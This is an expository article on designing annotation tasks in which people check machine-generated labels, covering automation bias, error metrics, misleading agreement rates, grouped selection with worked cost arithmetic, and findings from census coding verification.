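# Designing annotation tasks that make people check machine-generated labels

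## Machine labels, human checking and automation bias

Annotation is the work of attaching labels to data, such as a category for a photograph, a grammatical role for a word or an outline around an object. Developers use some labeled data to train a machine-learning model and hold back other labeled data to measure how often the trained model gets the label right. Annotators also rate what models produce. For *VeriTrail* (2025), a method of detecting unsupported statements in machine-written text, freelancers compared claims with nine or ten source articles and marked whether the articles supported them.

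Wrong labels do harm in training and in testing. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives the example of an annotator who mistakes construction vehicles in satellite images for a sign of industrial activity. A model trained on those labels learns the same mistake, and if the test labels contain it too, the test score will not reveal it.

People have long corrected labels produced by a program instead of labelling from scratch. In 1993 the makers of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical labels, compared the two methods and concluded that correcting was faster and gave better, more consistent labels, and many later projects copied them (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*). General-purpose language models can now label almost any kind of data at low cost, so reviewing machine labels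 has spread well beyond grammar. In *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a project that trains robots from recorded demonstrations, people no longer review all the raw data but concentrate on samples that automatic checks have flagged or that the labelling model was unsure about.

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built the data for a model that outlines every object matching a short phrase. In the first phase, a model proposed outlines and people accepted or rejected them, which yielded 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The team then trained a language model on those human verdicts and gave it much of the checking, which roughly doubled the rate of annotation and left people to work on the hardest cases. In a pipeline like this, a careless "accept" spoils one label and also trains the automatic checker on a wrong verdict.

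### Four tasks for one photograph

A machine label is one that a model assigns before any person has seen the item. For example, a model might mistakenly label a photograph of a husky "wolf".

Blind labelling hides the machine label. An annotator asked to identify the animal in a photograph, for example, sees only the photograph and can arrive at "husky" without the model's influence. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classifies text in several languages by attributes of the speaker, uses a variant in which annotators judge first and see the model's answer afterwards. Their first judgement stays independent, and they can still use the model's answer to notice things they overlooked.

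Pre-annotation shows the annotator a machine-generated label, such as "wolf" for a photograph, and asks them to confirm or correct it. Acceptance is the default if the label stands whenever the annotator does nothing.

A verification task asks annotators whether a proposed label is right instead of asking them what the label is. The simplest version is a single yes/no question, such as "Is this a wolf?" If the photograph shows a husky, answering "no" removes the wrong label but does not supply the right one. Google's photograph collection, *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), used this method and settled each question by majority vote. Seven people voted on each label when the annotators came from an online crowd. When the annotators were trained in-house staff, three voted on difficult classes such as ginger beer, and one person decided the easy ones.

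In grouped selection, the annotator sees several photographs that the model has labelled "wolf" and picks the ones that show wolves. Any photograph not picked loses its label or goes on for relabelling, so the model's label is rejected by default.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough, even when available evidence contradicts it. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when computers were taking over flight tasks such as planning routes and diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make automation-related mistakes. They defined the bias by its cause, which is that people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

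Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's recommendation without checking other information, or despite other information that contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students at a computer. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and they had to press a button in response to each of 100 events over the session. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenter warned this half that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges were always right.

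The aid gave no prompt for six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, and almost a quarter followed it every time. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

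The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. The aid prevented more mistakes than it caused, which is a reason not to simply remove the machine's suggestions.

In annotation, confirming "wolf" on the picture of the husky is an error of commission. Overlooking a sheep in the background because the model left it unlabelled is an error of omission. A verification task can catch only errors of commission, since it covers only the labels that the model has proposed. Carion and colleagues therefore added a separate check, in which annotators looked for objects that the model had failed to outline.

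Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments and connected automation bias with complacency, the poor monitoring of a system that people assume is working. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. In their account, the two overlap heavily, both occur in experts as well as novices, and training does not easily remove either. If that carries over to annotation, telling annotators to be careful will not be enough, and the task must also be designed to make them check the labels.

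People can also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's judgement and prefer a human one. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed people overall. An annotator with this bias may reject correct labels, such as "wolf" on a picture of a wolf. A task that reduces over-trust by making annotators suspicious can cause this error, so any test of it has to count both the wrong labels they accept and the correct labels they reject.

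### Counting both kinds of mistake

The count starts from a table with four cells, because a machine label is either right or wrong and the annotator either accepts or rejects it.

| | Machine label right | Machine label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator accepts** | *a*: good label kept | *b*: error missed |
| **Annotator rejects** | *c*: good label lost | *d*: error caught |

Beck and colleagues derive three measures from these cells:

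- Accuracy = (*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), the share of machine labels that the annotator handled correctly.
- Undercorrection rate = *b* / (*b* + *d*), the share of wrong machine labels that the annotator accepted.
- Overcorrection rate = *c* / (*a* + *c*), the share of correct machine labels that the annotator rejected.

Automation bias raises the undercorrection rate and algorithm aversion raises the overcorrection rate. Accuracy mixes the two, in proportions that depend on the model. If *p* is the share of machine labels that are wrong, then

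accuracy = 1 − [*p* × undercorrection rate + (1 − *p*) × overcorrection rate].

When the model is good, *p* is small and undercorrection hardly affects accuracy. Suppose 1,000 photographs are labelled "wolf" and 900 of them show wolves. An annotator who accepts every label without looking has 90% accuracy and an undercorrection rate of 100%. A second annotator catches 60 of the 100 errors but also rejects 90 correct labels. This annotator has an undercorrection rate of 40%, an overcorrection rate of 10% and an accuracy of 87%, lower than the first annotator's. But only 40 of the 850 labels the second annotator accepts are wrong, or 4.7%, compared with 10% for the first. Which annotator did better depends on how much harm it does to lose a wolf photograph compared with leaving a husky labelled "wolf" in the training data.

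The same formula makes it risky to compare accuracy across experiments. In the study by Beck and colleagues, where people checked figures taken from company reports, four of the seven scored items carried a wrong value. Someone who accepted every value would have scored 43%, compared with 90% on the wolves. The definitions are also lenient in counting an error as caught even when the annotator replaces it with another wrong label, such as changing a husky's label from "wolf" to "fox".

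None of this can be computed unless researchers know which machine labels are wrong. They need gold labels, which are trusted reference labels that usually come from experts. They can also plant seeded errors, which are samples whose labels they know to be wrong. Beck and colleagues did both. Experts had already established the true values, and the researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions by hand to control each mistake.

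### Why agreement can mislead

Gold labels are expensive, so many projects report agreement between annotators instead. Agreement is evidence of accuracy when people work separately, because two people who reach the same label independently are probably responding to something in the data. When both see the same machine suggestion, they may agree only because they both accepted it. Suppose a model mislabels ten of 100 photographs. Two annotators who accept every label agree on all 100 and are both wrong on ten. Two annotators who don't see the model's labels, and who each make ten random errors of their own, agree on only about 81, and nearly every error shows up as a disagreement that someone can look into. The pair who did no checking therefore has a much higher agreement score.

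Annotators agree more when they start from the same machine output. In the Penn Treebank comparison of 1993, agreement on parts of speech was 92.8% when annotators worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's labels. Agreement may have risen because the program's labels prevented slips, or because they led annotators to make the same mistakes.

Berzak and colleagues tried to separate the two. For each of 360 sentences, one trained student wrote the grammatical labels from scratch and a second reviewed them. Two more students reviewed the output of two different programs. Where the resulting versions differed, a fifth student ranked them without knowing their origin. On parts of speech, these judges preferred the human-based label in 64% of the disagreements with one program's corrected output. The figure for the other program was 57%, which was not statistically significant,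 but on grammatical structure the judges significantly preferred the human version to both. Each program also scored better when the researchers graded it against the corrected version of its own output. This bias appeared even though reviewers had to delete a mark on every line to approve it, a step the researchers had added to prevent passive approval. Nobody worked without the mark, so the experiment doesn't measure how much it helped.

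Agreement can also rise for good reasons. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, gave annotators the output of a highly accurate program for a similar grammatical task and found that they worked faster and more consistently, with no loss of quality. Higher agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether labels have become better or worse.

Adding more annotators does not solve the problem if they all see the same suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had groups of five people mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with suggestions from the language model GPT-4 and some without. Without suggestions, all five people assigned 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When the interface highlighted those labels in advance, the figure was 38%. The suggestions also raised GPT-4's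 measured F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and superfluous labels. The score was 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided people and 0.79 against those of people who had read the suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations. Themes in conversation are open to interpretation, so the experiment does not prove that the unaided labels were right, but it does show that the aided labels could no longer serve as an independent test of the model.

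The size of the effect varies with the material. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) showed people a proposed class for each object in four image collections and gathered at least eleven judgements per object. They then gathered a smaller set of judgements without proposals. People leaned clearly towards the proposed class in one general collection of photographs and on kitchen objects in another. They leaned weakly or not at all in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. The researchers attribute the difference to how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are.

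Projects differ in how much weight they give to agreement rates. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023) describes how reviewers checked 90,000 machine-transcribed images for Norway's historical population register, and concludes that one reviewer per image is enough because reviewers agreed so often. If those reviewers were looking at the same machine transcriptions, their agreement alone is not enough to support that conclusion. *nuReasoning* (2026) presents a dataset about unusual driving situations, with pre-annotations that experts review. It is more careful about its agreement rates, warning that they measure neither the accuracy of the final labels nor independent agreement between annotators.

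A better check is to compare aided annotators with unaided ones, which requires little more than a small set of blind labels. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) compared experts who received suggestions with experts who did not. The aided experts agreed slightly more with the model, and in one of the two subject areas they continued to do so after the suggestions stopped. But aided and unaided experts agreed with each other as much as two unaided experts did. This is stronger evidence than agreement among aided experts, however high, because one member of each pair had never seen the machine label.

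## How the grouped selection task works, with its arithmetic

Grouped selection puts every machine label in front of a person, but collects the judgements a screenful at a time. Suppose a project has 1,200 photographs of animals and a model that labels 90% of them correctly. The work then has five steps:

1. The model labels all 1,200 photographs. It gets 1,080 right and 120 wrong, though nobody yet knows which.
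2. Software sorts the photographs by machine label, so that everything labelled "wolf" lands in one pile and everything labelled "sheep" in another.
3. An annotator sees 12 photographs from one pile under a question such as "Which of these show a wolf?" The whole collection fills about 100 screens.
4. The annotator clicks the photographs that show a wolf and moves on.
5. The project keeps the machine label on every photograph the annotator clicked. The others go to another annotator, who labels them from scratch.

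Someone who never made a mistake would click 1,080 photographs and leave 120. Suppose the annotator has an undercorrection rate of 30% and an overcorrection rate of 5% (both figures are invented for the example). This annotator clicks 36 of the 120 wrongly labelled photographs and leaves 54 of the 1,080 correctly labelled ones. The project keeps 1,062 labels, of which 1,026 are right, so accuracy among the kept labels rises from 90% to 96.6%. The other 138 photographs go to relabelling. Since 54 of those already had the right label, it would be a mistake to tell the relabellers that the model got all 138 wrong.

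For some material, it is optimistic to assume that a model is right 90% of the time. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware in 24 classes, the machine label matched the human one on 77.9% of the test images. The researchers deliberately included images on which their labelling models disagreed, so the test set is probably harder than the rest. But two people who looked at the same image chose the same class only 74.0% of the time. With material like this, some "wrong" machine labels are cases where people would also disagree with each other, which makes undercorrection hard to define.

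### Select the right ones or select the wrong ones

The mirror design shows the same 12 photographs with the question, "Which of these do *not* show a wolf?" Every photograph the annotator doesn't select keeps its machine label, so this design accepts machine labels by default.

If the annotator examines every photograph and makes the same mistakes in both designs, the designs produce identical labels but require different numbers of clicks. A perfect annotator needs 1,080 clicks to select the correct photographs and 120 to select the wrong ones. For the imperfect annotator above, the numbers are 1,062 and 138. The mirror design needs fewer clicks whenever the model is right more than half the time.

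Dataset builders have used both defaults, sometimes explicitly to save effort. For *Places*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) collected photographs of scenes such as cliffs and bedrooms from search engines, and expected more than half of the results to be wrong. Workers saw one large image at a time, between small previews of its neighbours, with the answer preset to "No". They pressed the space bar to move past a bad image and another key to mark a good one. The images marked "Yes" then went through the same interface with the answer preset to "Yes", and workers changed 25.4% of them to "No".

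So on a second look, workers rejected a quarter of the images that someone had actively selected. Actively selecting an image doesn't guarantee that its label is correct, although some of the rejections may be due to workers defining a category's boundary differently. The two passes covered different sets of images, so we can't tell from them which default makes people more accurate.

*LSUN* (Yu, Seff and colleagues, 2015) built on this interface, kept the default at "No", and required two workers to confirm each label. *Visual Semantic Role Labeling* (2015) used the same default for yes/no questions about people in photographs.

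*Collaborative Learning of Semi-Supervised Clustering and Classification for Labeling Uncurated Data* (Mousavi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses the mirror design. Its system, Plud, sorts forensic photographs into groups that look alike. An expert clicks the ones that don't belong, and the rest get the label that fits the majority. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the researchers reviewed a new set of test images on a page where they could tick a box for each incorrect one.

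### What happens when the annotator stops looking

The choice of default matters most for photographs that the annotator never examines. According to *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), people tend to stop inspecting outputs that a system has not flagged for review. Suppose the annotator skips a fifth of the tiles, regardless of whether their labels are right. Of these 240 photographs, 216 have the right label and 24 the wrong one. Accepting by default lets all 24 errors into the dataset, while rejecting by default keeps them out but sends all 240 photographs for relabelling, 216 of them needlessly.

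Adding the annotator's ordinary mistakes on the other 960 photographs gives these totals, rounded to whole photographs:

| | No skipping | Skipping, accept by default | Skipping, reject by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels kept | 1,062 | 1,090 | 850 |
| Wrong labels among them | 36 | 53 | 29 |
| Share of kept labels that are right | 96.6% | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Photographs sent for relabelling | 138 | 110 | 350 |

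In general, let *u* and *o* be the undercorrection and overcorrection rates on the tiles the annotator examines, and let *s* be the share skipped. Under accept by default, the overall undercorrection rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*, or 44% here. Under reject by default, it is (1 − *s*)*u*, or 24%, while the overcorrection rate rises from 5% to *s* + (1 − *s*)*o*, also 24%. Reject by default therefore makes skipped tiles add to overcorrection instead of undercorrection, but it doesn't reduce errors on the tiles the annotator examines and misjudges.

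The last row of the table may matter as much as the error counts. When an annotator skips tiles under accept by default, fewer photographs come back for relabelling, which is also what would happen if the model had improved. Under reject by default, skipping tiles more than doubles the relabelling queue, and someone will probably question the increase.

Reject by default requires 1/*p* relabellings for each error it keeps out, where *p* is the share of machine labels that are wrong. At 90% accuracy, that is ten relabellings per error, or about a minute of work if each takes six seconds. At 99% accuracy, it is a hundred relabellings, or ten minutes. The extra work might be worthwhile for a medical test set, but probably not for a large training set that can tolerate some noise.

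If someone else does the relabelling, an annotator paid by the screen can save time by skipping tiles under either default. Making the same person relabel the tiles they leave unselected would remove that temptation but create a worse one, because the easiest way to avoid relabelling is to select everything.

### Selecting everything

An annotator who clicks all 12 tiles on every screen keeps all 120 wrong labels, as does one who clicks nothing in the mirror design. Reject by default makes this carelessness more work, since it takes 1,200 clicks, but can't prevent it.

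The temptation to answer "all of them" grows as the model improves. If each label has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that a screen of *n* tiles contains no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 12 tiles, 28% of screens are entirely correct at 90% accuracy, 54% at 95%, and 89% at 99%. At 99% accuracy, an annotator will soon learn to expect "all of them" to be the right answer. A project could seed errors to break the pattern. It could also enlarge the screens, since only 62% of 48-tile screens would be free of errors at 99% accuracy, but annotators may then pay less attention to each tile.

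Real errors tend to cluster, because a model confuses some classes far more often than others. As a result, more screens are entirely correct than the formula predicts, and the remaining screens have more errors each. An annotator could check hundreds of correctly labeled sheep and then reach a run of screens where several of the animals labeled "wolf" are huskies.

A "select all" button undoes the design more directly, because once an annotator presses it and starts looking for tiles to deselect, the labels on that screen are accepted by default. *Using Simulation to Aid the Design and Optimization of Intelligent User Interfaces* (Zhang, Tennekes and colleagues, 2021) describes a checking tool with commands that mark a whole screen as true, mark it as false or reverse every label on it. In one example, marking everything as true first reduces the work on a screen of 20 items from ten separate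 corrections to three actions.

### What the task costs

Clicks are only part of the cost, since the annotator also has to look at the tiles and someone has to relabel the rejects. Let *k* be the share of machine labels that the annotator accepts:

*k* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) + *pu*

In the example without skipping, *k* is 0.885. Let *G* be the time it takes to look over a screen of *n* tiles, *C* the time per click, *V* the time to answer one yes/no question about a single photograph, and *R* the time to label one photograph from scratch. The average time per photograph is then:

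- Grouped selection of the correct ones: *G*/*n* + *kC* + (1 − *k*)*R*
- Grouped selection of the wrong ones: *G*/*n* + (1 − *k*)*C* + (1 − *k*)*R*
- Single verification: *V* + (1 − *k*)*R*
- Blind labelling: *R*

Researchers have measured *V* quite well. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna, Hata and colleagues found that workers going at their own pace averaged 1.7 seconds per image. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021), a book chapter on the same technique, breaks this down into 1.5 seconds for an easy concept, 1.7 for a medium one and 1.9 for a hard one. Yu and colleagues' workers usually finished 205 images within five minutes, or under 1.5 seconds each.

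*R* depends heavily on the number of classes. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a collection of everyday scenes, has 91 categories. Asking a yes/no question about each one for every image was judged too expensive, so annotators first answered questions about broad groups such as "animal".

The best estimate of how *R* compares with *V* comes from Beck, Killamsetty and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Active Learning*. They model the cost of labelling *N* samples with machine suggestions as

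cost = *c*ᵥ × (number of correct suggestions) + *c*ₐ × (number of wrong suggestions),

where *c*ᵥ is the cost of confirming a correct suggestion and *c*ₐ the cost of replacing a wrong one. To estimate the two, they asked volunteers to label about 100 images from each of four collections, which included house numbers and aerial views of land. The tool suggested a label that was right half the time. Volunteers either moved on to the next image or picked another label from a menu. Replacing a wrong label generally took three to four times as long as confirming a right one.

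If *c*ₐ is three times *c*ᵥ, labelling the 1,200 photographs takes 1,080 + 3 × 120 = 1,440 units with suggestions and 3,600 without, a saving of 60%. There are reasons to treat this saving as an upper bound. The researchers equate replacing a wrong suggestion with labelling from scratch, but every image in their experiment came with a suggestion, so they never timed labelling without one. They also dropped every image that a volunteer labelled wrongly, which removes the cases where someone accepted a bad suggestion. Half the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, so volunteers had good reason to check each one. People may go faster when 90% are right, partly because they check less.

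The model of Beck, Killamsetty and colleagues applies to pre-annotation, where the person who finds an error fixes it immediately. But in grouped selection, one annotator looks at the photograph and rejects it, and another has to look at it afresh. Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation*, analysed the same trade-off for boxes drawn around objects. If checking a proposed box takes *t*ᵥ seconds and drawing one takes *t*_D, then checking first takes *t*ᵥ + (1 − *a*)*t*_D on average, where *a* is the chance that the annotator accepts the proposal. Checking first is faster than drawing straight away only if *a* > *t*ᵥ/*t*_D.

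If a check takes 1.8 seconds and a slow drawing method takes 25.5, checking a box first saves time on average when the box has more than a 7% chance of acceptance. With a drawing method that takes 7 seconds, the threshold is 26%. In simulations with the faster method and a strict standard for boxes, a weak model's first proposal was usually wrong, and checking it before drawing took 7.62 seconds per object, compared with 7.00 for drawing alone. A stronger model reduced the time with checking to 3.45 seconds.

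The equivalent rule for grouped selection is that it beats blind labelling if

*k* > (*G*/*n*) / (*R* − *C*).

Suppose *R* is 6 seconds, about three and a half times the 1.7 seconds for a single check, each click takes one second, and looking takes half a second per tile. Grouped selection then saves time as long as annotators accept more than 10% of the machine labels, which they would even with a poor model.

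Single verification is much stiffer competition. The relabelling terms cancel, and grouped selection of the correct ones wins only if *G*/*n* + *kC* < *V*. With the same numbers, the annotator has to look over 12 photographs in less than ten seconds. For all 1,200 photographs, with the same error rates throughout, the times come out like this:

| Method | Checking | Relabelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
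| Blind labelling | none | 120 min | 120 min |
| Single verification | 34 min | 14 min | 48 min |
| Select the correct ones, 0.5 s of looking per tile | 28 min | 14 min | 42 min |
| Select the correct ones, 1 s of looking per tile | 38 min | 14 min | 52 min |
| Select the wrong ones, 0.5 s of looking per tile | 12 min | 14 min | 26 min |
| Select the wrong ones, 1 s of looking per tile | 22 min | 14 min | 36 min |

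Half a second more or less spent looking at each tile determines whether selecting the correct tiles is faster or slower than asking about each photograph separately. The closest everyday equivalent is the CAPTCHA, the puzzle in which website visitors click every tile with, say, a traffic light. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) found that people took 18 seconds on average to solve Google's image puzzle, and 22 seconds when it came up during another task. These puzzles usually have nine or sixteen tiles, so people spent between 1.1 and 2.4 seconds per tile, clicks included. The 1.7 seconds for a single check is in the middle of that range, so grouped selection has no clear time advantage.

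The mirror design has better results, though from very little data. In a test by Mousavi and colleagues, one user took 4 minutes 41 seconds to label 150 photographs with pre-sorted groups, and 13 minutes 22 seconds when picking out each class from a single unsorted page. For 300 photographs, the times were 11 minutes 34 seconds and 43 minutes 52 seconds. The researchers did not report how many misplaced photographs the user overlooked, so some of the time saved could come from leaving errors uncorrected. Grouping is not always faster. With *VisJSClassificator* (2019), a tool in which users gather pictures into clusters themselves, all three participants took longer to label 85 pictures than with a standard labelling tool.

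The number of items per screen also affects how long the task takes. Zhang and colleagues modelled the time for a screen as the sum of fetching it, glancing over it, examining each item, correcting the errors and using any whole-screen commands. They ran a simulation using measured times from four real tasks, including finding solar panels in aerial images for the Dutch statistics office. Total time was usually lowest with 12 or 20 items per screen and rose with fewer or more. Their simulated users never misjudged an item, so the fastest screen size may not be the one at which people catch the most errors.

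All of these formulas wrongly reward over-trust, because an annotator who accepts more wrong labels raises *k* and so reduces the relabelling left to do. Some models of annotation time also leave out inspection. *Sample Selection for Efficient Image Annotation* (Adhikari, Rahtu and Huttunen, 2021) counts the full labelling time for each box an annotator adds and half of it for each one removed, but no time for inspecting a box that was already right. Inspection is most of the work when the model is good, and it may get harder as errors become rarer. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Benenson and colleagues in which later rounds of correcting outlines took longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find.

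A fair comparison therefore has to include accuracy. If people who label from scratch get a share *r* of photographs wrong, the final error rate under grouped selection is *pu* + (1 − *k*)*r*. That is lower than *r* whenever *r* is greater than *pu*/*k*, the error rate among the kept labels. In the example *pu*/*k* is 3.4%, so grouped selection would be more accurate than labelling from scratch, as well as faster, if *r* is above 3.4%. The real threshold is probably higher, because the photographs that reach relabelling will tend to be the difficult ones.

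### Odd errors and shared errors

On a grouped screen, some wrong labels are easier to spot than others, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. A sheep among eleven wolves stands out at a glance, and Mousavi and colleagues designed Plud around people's ability to spot outliers like this. But twelve huskies that the model has labelled "wolf" look like a coherent set, so the annotator would have to compare the photographs with their memory of what a wolf looks like.

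Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They relabelled the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, an American snake that evolved to look almost the same. The team settled which snake it was by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Almost anyone shown a full screen of sidewinders under the heading "horned viper" would accept the label.

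Suppose that half of the 120 errors are odd ones, of which the annotator misses 10%, and half are shared ones, of which the annotator misses 50%. The overall undercorrection rate is still 30%, but 30 of the 36 remaining errors are now shared. Because these all err in the same direction, a model trained on the labels is more likely to learn the mistake than if the errors were scattered. A second annotator also helps less than if all errors were equally hard to catch. If two people had to confirm each label independently, about 11 equally hard errors would remain, compared with about 16 in the mixture, nearly all of them shared. Reject by default doesn't prevent the shared errors, because the annotator looks at these photographs and actively selects them.

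The order of the photographs in each pile therefore affects how easily annotators notice errors. If the software shuffles the photographs labelled "wolf", huskies will usually appear next to real wolves and the annotator can compare them. If it groups similar images, the huskies may fill whole screens. Designers who want to save time have a reason to group them. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, reordering items so that whole screens needed the same answer cut the total time, because one command could label every item on a screen. This works well if the annotator recognises the error, but an annotator who doesn't can accept a whole screen of mislabelled huskies at once.

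Reference images partly solve this problem. On the review page for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, half of the rows showed existing images of the class being reviewed. A screen of huskies labeled "wolf" would look much less convincing above two rows of reference images, provided those images do show wolves.

Comparison within a group can also mislead in the other direction. A white wolf among eleven grey ones looks out of place, and an annotator may leave it out. Relabeling the rejects can return the wolf to the dataset, but if the project drops them, the dataset gradually loses its unusual members, and a model trained on it gets fewer of the examples it most needs.

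### Hidden alternatives and missing members

A grouped screen names only one class, so an annotator who hasn't thought of huskies may accept one as a wolf. When Zhou and colleagues had workers label scenes, the workers put canyons and buttes under "mountain" and jacuzzis under "indoor swimming pool". The researchers concluded that "Does this belong to A or B?" is an easier question than "Does this belong to A?" They identified 53 confusable pairs and had workers sort those images again, showing them examples of both classes and adding "neither" as a third option.

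Volkov and colleagues gave each annotator a family of related classes, so that easily confused classes would come up together. They also displayed a model's top 20 guesses for each image, with example pictures. In an earlier case study on difficult images, their annotators had changed or extended their labels about half the time after seeing a conflicting answer from the language model GPT-4o. Showing alternatives can expose mistakes, but the team acknowledges that the predictions may also nudge annotators' decisions.

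Like any verification task, grouped selection also can't catch missing labels. There could be many of these, since Volkov and colleagues found that a third of ImageNet's validation images need more than one label.

The last limit is that each photograph appears only on screens for the class the model assigned it. A photograph of a wolf that the model has labelled "husky" never appears on a wolf screen. An annotator can reject it on a husky screen, but it joins the wolf class only if someone then relabels it. If the annotator wrongly accepts it as a husky, the wolf class loses it permanently, and careful checking of the wolf screens won't reveal the loss. Under reject by default, a project that discards rejected photographs to save money gets cleaner classes but never recovers the mislabelled ones.

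Some rejected images can be recovered without relabelling them all by hand. After two rounds of checking, Zhou and colleagues had 53 million images without a category, some of which were good examples of a scene other than the one searched for. They trained a classifier on the images workers had approved and used it to propose new categories for the rest. For categories that were short of examples, they sent proposals with a confidence above 0.8 back to workers, with the default again set to "No". This added about 3 million images to the dataset, though any the classifier overlooked stayed out. The classifier was right only 32% of the time on the researchers' validation images, which made it too inaccurate to label images on its own, but it only had to find candidates for people to check.

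## What psychology and survey research predict

The worked example assumed that annotators accept 30% of the wrong labels they look at. We can't derive the real figure from theory, but survey offices and psychologists have spent decades studying tasks that resemble grouped selection, and their results lead to testable predictions.

### Checking another person's code

Statistical offices faced this problem earlier, with human clerks. A census form asks people to describe their job in their own words, and a clerk called a coder assigns the answer a number from a fixed list. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes two ways to check the result. In dependent verification, a second clerk sees the first coder's number and changes it if it looks wrong. Pre-annotation is dependent verification with a machine as the first coder. In independent verification,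 other coders assign numbers to the same form without seeing the first coder's number, and a rule such as a majority vote determines the final one.

Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that half of all wrong codes survive dependent verification. The office had tested this on forms from the 1965 census, which three skilled coders recoded separately to provide a reference. In one subsample, the original coders made 19 errors in 1,147 cases on an easy question, the person's relationship to the head of the household. Verifiers reduced these to 9, a drop of 53%. On the harder question of industry, they reduced 80 errors in 548 cases to 53, a drop of only 34%. Lyberg warns that the method probably makes verifiers look worse than they were, because some of the "errors" matched the answer of one of the three skilled coders.

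American results were similar. Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, describes medical coding at the National Center for Health Statistics. Dependent verifiers there and at the Census Bureau accepted up to 70% of wrong codes but almost never changed a right one. They did better on items that needed little judgement, such as sex or age.

Missed errors also make the office overestimate the quality of its coding. Harris considers a plan in which a verifier inspects 90 codes and passes the batch if no more than seven look wrong. When 14% of the codes are wrong, the batch has a 5% chance of passing if the verifier catches every error and a 71% chance if the verifier misses half. A project that estimates its model's accuracy from annotators' rejections can overestimate it in the same way.

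Independent verification works better but costs more. When three coders separately coded causes of death, all three agreed in 90.3% of cases, and their shared code was right 98.5% of the time. When only two agreed, the majority code was right slightly less than 80% of the time. Overall, Harris puts the accuracy of majority codes at about 97%. The majority can still be wrong when two coders make the same mistake. Lyberg gives the example of a rule that assigns code 111 to one diagnosis, or 123 if a second diagnosis is also listed. If two coders stop reading the rule before the exception, they will outvote a third who followed all of it.

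The bias also appears when people check address lists, which survey organisations use to draw samples of homes. In the experiment in *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing*, fieldworkers who received an existing list tended not to add missing homes or delete entries that didn't belong. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report that fieldworkers added 81% of the missing homes, while coders who checked other coders' work missed at least half of the errors. The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on the task.

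Grouped selection is still dependent verification, because the question "Which of these show a wolf?" reveals the machine label. If seeing the label causes undercorrection, annotators should accept roughly half to two-thirds of the wrong labels and reject very few correct ones. A much lower undercorrection rate on similarly difficult material would mean that something else about the task, such as its layout or default, counteracts the bias.

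### Four principles

Lyberg and colleagues trace the failures of dependent verification to four principles, which Beck and colleagues restate for machine labels:

1. People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a suggestion without evaluating it thoroughly.
2. They rely on rules of thumb instead of assessing each case carefully.
3. Liking, similarity or trust in a source can override reasoning.
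4. They expect a system to follow some logic, so they assume there is a reason behind its suggestions even when it has made a mistake.

The effort principle favours grouped selection. In pre-annotation, accepting a label usually takes the least work. On a grouped screen, accepting a label takes a click and rejecting it takes nothing, so annotators should accept fewer labels, both wrong and right. Someone else has to relabel the rejects, because extra work for each rejection would cancel this advantage. Beck and colleagues tested a version of this idea by requiring some annotators to supply a corrected value for each suggestion they rejected.

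People often judge a source by its first few answers. An annotator whose first five screens of images labeled "wolf" contain only wolves may decide that the labels are reliable and start clicking every image. If so, annotators who begin with correct screens should miss more errors later than those who begin with screens that include errors, even when the later screens are identical.

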